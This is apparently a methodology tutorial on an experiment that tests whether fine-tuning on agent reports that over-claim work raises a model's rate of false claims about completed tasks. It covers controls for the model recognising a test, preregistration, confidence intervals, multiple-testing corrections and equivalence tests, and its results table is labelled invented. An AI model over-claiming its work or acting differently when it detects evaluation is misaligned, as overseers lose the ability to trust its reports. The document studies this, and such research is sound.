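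Such labels miss any suspicion that the model does not write down. Removing the attempts in which it mentions a test would be another adjustment for something that training may have changed. It is better to make two versions of each task, one with obvious signs of a test, such as a folder called "eval_case_17", and one with the names and minor clutter of a real office. If delta is ten points in the artificial version and zero in the realistic one, the experimenter should not expect a difference in ordinary use. If it is about ten points in both, recognition of the test is a less likely explanation, though the models might still recognise the realistic version as a test.

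### Which controls to run first

With three training runs per dataset, the two main arms require six runs. The table shows how much training each control would add:

| Rival explanation | Control | Extra runs | Result against the data explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fine-tuning raises the rate | Base model and neutral fine-tune | 3 | The neutral fine-tune matches the over-claiming arm |
| The training environment raises it | The same environment without the loophole | 3 | The control rises just as much |
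| Another feature of the data matters | A 50% mixture | 3 | The rates follow no order |
| Another feature of the data matters | A prompt that asks for over-claims, and a placebo | 6 | Both prompts give the same rate |
| The base model is peculiar | Both datasets on a second base model | 6 | Delta is near zero |
| The model is weaker, wordier or more evasive | Side measurements | 0 | One of them accounts for the gap |
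| The model recognises the test | Artificial and realistic tasks | 0 | Delta disappears on realistic tasks |

On a small budget, the experimenter should test the base model, train both main arms and the neutral fine-tune three times each, and take the side measurements. If she can afford only seven training runs instead of nine, she can train the neutral fine-tune once and treat its rate as a rough guide. She should not cut each main arm to a single run, because the difference between the arms might then be due to chance, and no control could rule that out.

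Next she should add the realistic versions of the tasks, which require some writing but no training. After that she should add the second base model, since fine-tuning experiments have often given different results in different models. Then she should test the prompt that asks for over-claims and its placebo, followed by the 50% mixture. Someone using datasets that other people built should run the prompt test before adding the second base model, because those datasets probably differ in more than the accuracy of their reports.

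## Analysing the results and stating what they show

Before training the ten final models, the experimenter writes an analysis plan and deposits it in a public registry that records the date. Its main entries follow from the decisions she has already made:

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Main measure | Share of reports with a statement that the log contradicts, averaged over tasks |
| Denominator | All 1,250 reports from each model, including refusals and empty reports |
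| Direction | Over-claiming arm minus accurate arm, expected to be positive |
| Exclusions | None, but she repeats attempts that fail for technical reasons outside the model |
| Test | A 95% interval that allows for new training runs and new task families; she claims a difference if it excludes zero |
| Smallest difference of interest | Ten percentage points |

The plan also lists the five seeds, the judge's version and rubric, and the secondary measures.

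Experiments on language models are easy to repeat, so a researcher can try many versions and report the one that worked. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated this for anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to register their exact prompts and model versions, and to disclose how many variants they tried during development.

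An experimenter could write and date her plan after seeing results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) ruled this out by registering its protocol before the models for its main test existed. The experimenter can do the same by registering her plan before she trains the final models, as long as she discloses what she learned from the two pilot models.

The rules for excluding outputs can decide a result. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical omissions, registered a test that ignores empty outputs and averages the scores within each scenario. The analysis it ran instead used single responses and gave GPT-5.2's empty outputs an omission score of 4, far above the test's threshold of 0.5. Under the registered rules, five of the six models passed the test and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08).

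Researchers disagree about how to handle such a deviation. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) had committed to calling every claim "descriptive only" after any recorded deviation, and its fourth study lost all its confirmatory claims because of one. This rule prevents researchers from excusing their own deviations, but it treats a trivial fault as severely as a changed outcome measure. *IatroBench* prints the registered and actual analyses side by side. The experimenter does this too and gives the registered result first.

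She also waits until all ten models are finished before calculating delta. If she kept adding runs until the difference became significant, she would raise the false-positive rate. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) simulated studies that checked for significance 100 times as data came in, and 37.6% of them found an effect that did not exist.

### The invented results

After correction for judge errors, the ten models have these over-claim rates:

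| Seed | Over-claiming arm | Accurate arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 31% | 13 points |
| 2 | 38% | 27% | 11 points |
| 3 | 41% | 35% | 6 points |
| 4 | 35% | 29% | 6 points |
| 5 | 42% | 28% | 14 points |
| Mean | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

The rates have a standard deviation of 3.5 points in the over-claiming arm and 3.2 in the accurate arm. The standard error of delta across training runs is therefore

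$$\sqrt{\frac{3.5^2}{5} + \frac{3.2^2}{5}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}.$$

With five runs per arm, the multiplier is 2.31 instead of 1.96, so the 95% interval is 10 ± 4.9, or about 5 to 15 points. Analysing the five within-seed differences gives almost the same interval, 5.3 to 14.7.

That interval describes new training runs tested on the same 250 tasks. To allow for new tasks, she calculates delta separately in each of the 25 families. These 25 values have a standard deviation of 17.5 points, which gives a standard error of 17.5/√25, or 3.5 points. Combining the two sources of error gives

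$$\sqrt{2.1^2 + 3.5^2} \approx 4.1 \text{ points},$$

and an interval of about 2 to 18 points. Each interval answers a different question:

| What would change in a repeat | Standard error | 95% interval | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.6 points | 8.8 to 11.2 | These ten models differ on these tasks |
| Answers and training runs | 2.1 points | 5 to 15 | The two datasets lead to different rates on these tasks |
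| Answers, runs and task families | 4.1 points | 2 to 18 | The two datasets lead to different rates on tasks of this kind |

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on all the questions the benchmark could have included. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in their accuracy on the benchmark but not on that wider set of questions.

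The widest interval excludes zero, so the experimenter can claim that the over-claiming reports led to more over-claiming on tasks of this kind than the accurate ones did. The interval also contains values well below ten points, so she can't claim that the difference is large enough to matter.

### Treating every answer as independent

Each arm produced 6,250 reports. A researcher who treated them all as independent would calculate a standard error of

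$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{6250} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{6250}} \approx 0.0085,$$

or 0.85 points, and an interval of 8.3 to 11.7. This is about a fifth as wide as the interval for new runs and tasks. If the datasets had no effect on average, this researcher would still announce a difference about 68% of the time.

Treating related questions as independent makes the standard error too small, by an amount that varies between tests. Miller calculated standard errors both ways. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, but on another reading test it was only 10% larger.

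An interval that doesn't account for variation between training runs can show a difference between two models trained with the same recipe. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) trained two language-model designs with two seeds each. For one design, the two resulting models differed significantly in prediction error.

### A mixed model or a bootstrap

The calculation above works because every model attempted every task five times. If many reports were missing, or if the experimenter wanted to adjust for a task's length, she could fit a mixed-effects logistic model to the individual reports:

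$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + u_{\text{family}} + v_{\text{task}} + A\,(b_{\text{family}} + c_{\text{task}}) + s_{\text{run}}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of an over-claim, and $A$ is 1 in the over-claiming arm and 0 in the other. The terms $u$ and $v$ allow some families and tasks to produce more over-claims in both arms. The terms $b$ and $c$ allow the training data to have a larger effect on some families and tasks than on others, and $s$ represents random variation between training runs. The statistical model treats these five terms as random draws from normal distributions and estimates how much each varies.

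The effect of the arm, $\beta_1$, is a fixed number because the experimenter chose the two datasets deliberately. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* uses the same reasoning when it treats test items as random and models as fixed. Since $\beta_1$ is in log-odds, the experimenter converts it to percentage points by averaging the predicted rates over tasks.

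Leaving out $b_{\text{family}}$ would make the interval too narrow, because $u_{\text{family}}$ largely cancels out of the difference between the arms.

NIST reports that models of this type often give narrower intervals than simple averages do, but require more assumptions. They can also fail without an obvious warning. In one of Mandujano Reyes's simulations, the software estimated the variation between clusters as zero, although the simulated data contained clusters. If $s_{\text{run}}$ were wrongly estimated as zero, the interval would not account for random variation between training runs.

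A bootstrap needs fewer assumptions. The program draws 25 families at random from the 25, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the tasks in each drawn family. It also draws five seeds with replacement, takes both models trained with each, and recalculates delta. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the deltas form the interval.

This method suits complicated estimates, because the program can repeat the whole calculation, including the judge correction, on every draw, but it works poorly with few training runs. If the program drew runs separately in each arm and kept the tasks fixed, the interval would be about 6 to 14 points instead of 5 to 15. The experimenter therefore uses the simple calculation for her main result and the other two methods as checks.

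### Several measures and many families

The experimenter tests her main measure at the full 5% level, but her secondary measures need a correction for multiple testing. Suppose five of them give the p-values below:

| Secondary measure | p-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 0.004 | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
| False claims per hundred claims | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
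| Omissions | 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Denials of finished work | 0.030 | 0.0250 | 0.040 |
| Refusals | 0.300 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit. The first two differences here are significant by this method.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. It accepts every result up to the last row whose p-value is within its limit, which here gives four differences. It therefore detects more real effects but also allows more false positives.

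Such corrections often remove results that looked significant. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models in pairs and found that five of the 15 differences were significant before correction, but only three afterwards. When Chandrahas applied Holm's method to a published comparison of nine models, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant. That count of three may be too high, because Chandrahas did not have each model's answers to individual questions and so could not pair the results.

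The problem is worse for the 25 task families. If the training data had no effect in any of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be $1 - 0.95^{25}$, or 72%. The experimenter wants to know which families to study further, so she can accept a few false positives and control the false discovery rate.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studies this problem in automated searches for patterns in a model's behaviour, where one model proposes hypotheses about another and sends it queries to test them. The paper uses two text tasks and three image tasks. One text task is to find dishes whose recipes a model writes at greater length in French than in English. One image task is to find situations in which an image generator draws too many cats of one colour.

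Nobody has a complete list of a model's real behaviours, so the researchers checked each reported behaviour with 100 new queries. Existing methods rely on the searching model's own judgement, and their estimated false discovery rates were 0.4 or higher.

Their first remedy was to use half the queries to search for differences and the other half to test the findings on fresh data. They converted each test result into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 when the behaviour is absent. An e-value is like the money left after starting with one dollar and betting that the behaviour is present, at odds that are fair if it is absent. To keep the false discovery rate at or below $\alpha$ across $K$ hypotheses, the method finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$ largest e-values are all at least $K/(\alpha k)$, and accepts the corresponding hypotheses. With 25 families and a rate of 10%, a single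 discovery would need an e-value of at least 250, but five discoveries would need at least 50 each.

This brought the false discovery rate down to about 10% but lost 36% of the true discoveries on average. One reason may be that a researcher must fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance, and a higher maximum makes the test stricter. The team's new method, DISCO, instead uses the number of hypotheses tested. To keep the guarantee valid, it hides the target model's answers and the exact e-values from the part that chooses the next hypothesis. It also stops testing a hypothesis after a fixed number of rounds or once the evidence is strong enough.

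DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee. The behaviours it found might depend on the prompts used in the search, because the researchers did not test them on other prompts. Estimates of the false discovery rate also vary widely between runs.

The experimenter needs fresh tasks for any family that stands out. Her list of 25 families is fixed, so she does not need a method that adapts to the number of hypotheses.

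### When the difference is small or absent

Suppose a smaller version of the experiment, with three runs per arm and ten families, had found a delta of two points. The standard error would be about 6.2 points. With so few runs and families the multiplier is about 2.17, so the 95% interval would run from about −11 to 15 points. That result would be compatible with no effect, an effect large enough to matter, or an effect in the opposite direction, so the experimenter could conclude very little.

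With the planned five runs and 25 families, the standard error would be 4.1 points. To show that the models are practically equal, she runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to reject a delta of ten points or more and the other to reject a delta of −10 or less. Both tests reject exactly when the 90% interval for delta lies between −10 and 10. Here the interval runs from about −5 to 9, so she can conclude that any difference is smaller than the ten points she cares about.

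This conclusion depends on the margin. With a margin of five points, the same result would be inconclusive. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, five of ten model pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in prediction error, and all ten did with 0.03. A researcher should therefore choose the margin beforehand and give a reason for it. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose five points because the gap between its groups of models was 30 to 48 points, and also reported results for three and seven.

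*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one its data support. In the second example above, that margin would be about nine points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also reports such margins but warns that they only rule out effects larger than the margin. Whether the remaining effects are too small to matter is a separate judgement.

Claims of equality often lack this support. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, and none stated a margin in advance. In Singh's own experiment, two compressed versions of one model differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 maths questions, but they often got different questions right, with 9.1% answered correctly only by one version and 8.5% only by the other.

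Singh calculates that showing equality within two points with 80% power would take 2,730 questions at this level of disagreement. The true number is probably about 3,780, because Singh's formula allows for a chance error beyond only one of the two margins. The experimenter would also have difficulty showing equality, since her design would show it within ten points only a little over half the time even if delta were exactly zero.

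### Four claims and the evidence for each

Patra and Jha argue that a result supports a claim only if the study's design and the statistical method both fit that claim. The same ten points can support claims of very different strength:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| These two models differ on these tasks | Several answers per task, and scoring that works equally well for both models |
| Training on these two datasets leads to different over-claim rates on tasks of this kind | Several training runs per arm and many task families that neither dataset contains |
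| The false claims in the reports caused the difference | Matched reports, an audit of the datasets, and side measurements that rule out a weaker or more evasive model |
| The accuracy of training reports changes reporting in general | Several base models, newly written reports, unfamiliar domains and formats, and realistic tasks |

The first pair of models is enough to support the first claim. Their rates differ by 13 points, with an interval of about 10 to 16 points that accounts only for variation in the sampled answers. The second claim relies on all ten models and the interval of 2 to 18 points.

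If the experimenter finds no other explanation in the audit and side measurements, she can make the third claim for her base model. She might write that, on new tasks that contain an obstacle, false claims in the training reports raised the over-claim rate by ten points compared with accurate claims.

The experiment does not establish the fourth claim. Finding the same result in two or three more base models would make the claim more plausible, especially if another team wrote the reports and tasks.

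### What to publish

Singh found that none of the 16 claims came with results for each test item on the relevant tasks, and five gave too little information to assess at all. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, also asks for a dated public plan and a statement of the claim that the results should support. For the over-claiming experiment, other researchers would need:

- the registered plan, the pilot history and every deviation
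- both training sets and the results of their audit
- the exact base model, the training settings, and the seed and over-claim rate of every run
- the held-out tasks, with their families
- one row per report, giving the arm, run, task and labels, with a link to the report and its log
- the judge's version and rubric, and its error rates in each arm
- delta with its interval, the sources of variation that the interval includes, and the smallest difference of interest
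- the over-claim rates of the base model and the neutral fine-tune
- the analysis code
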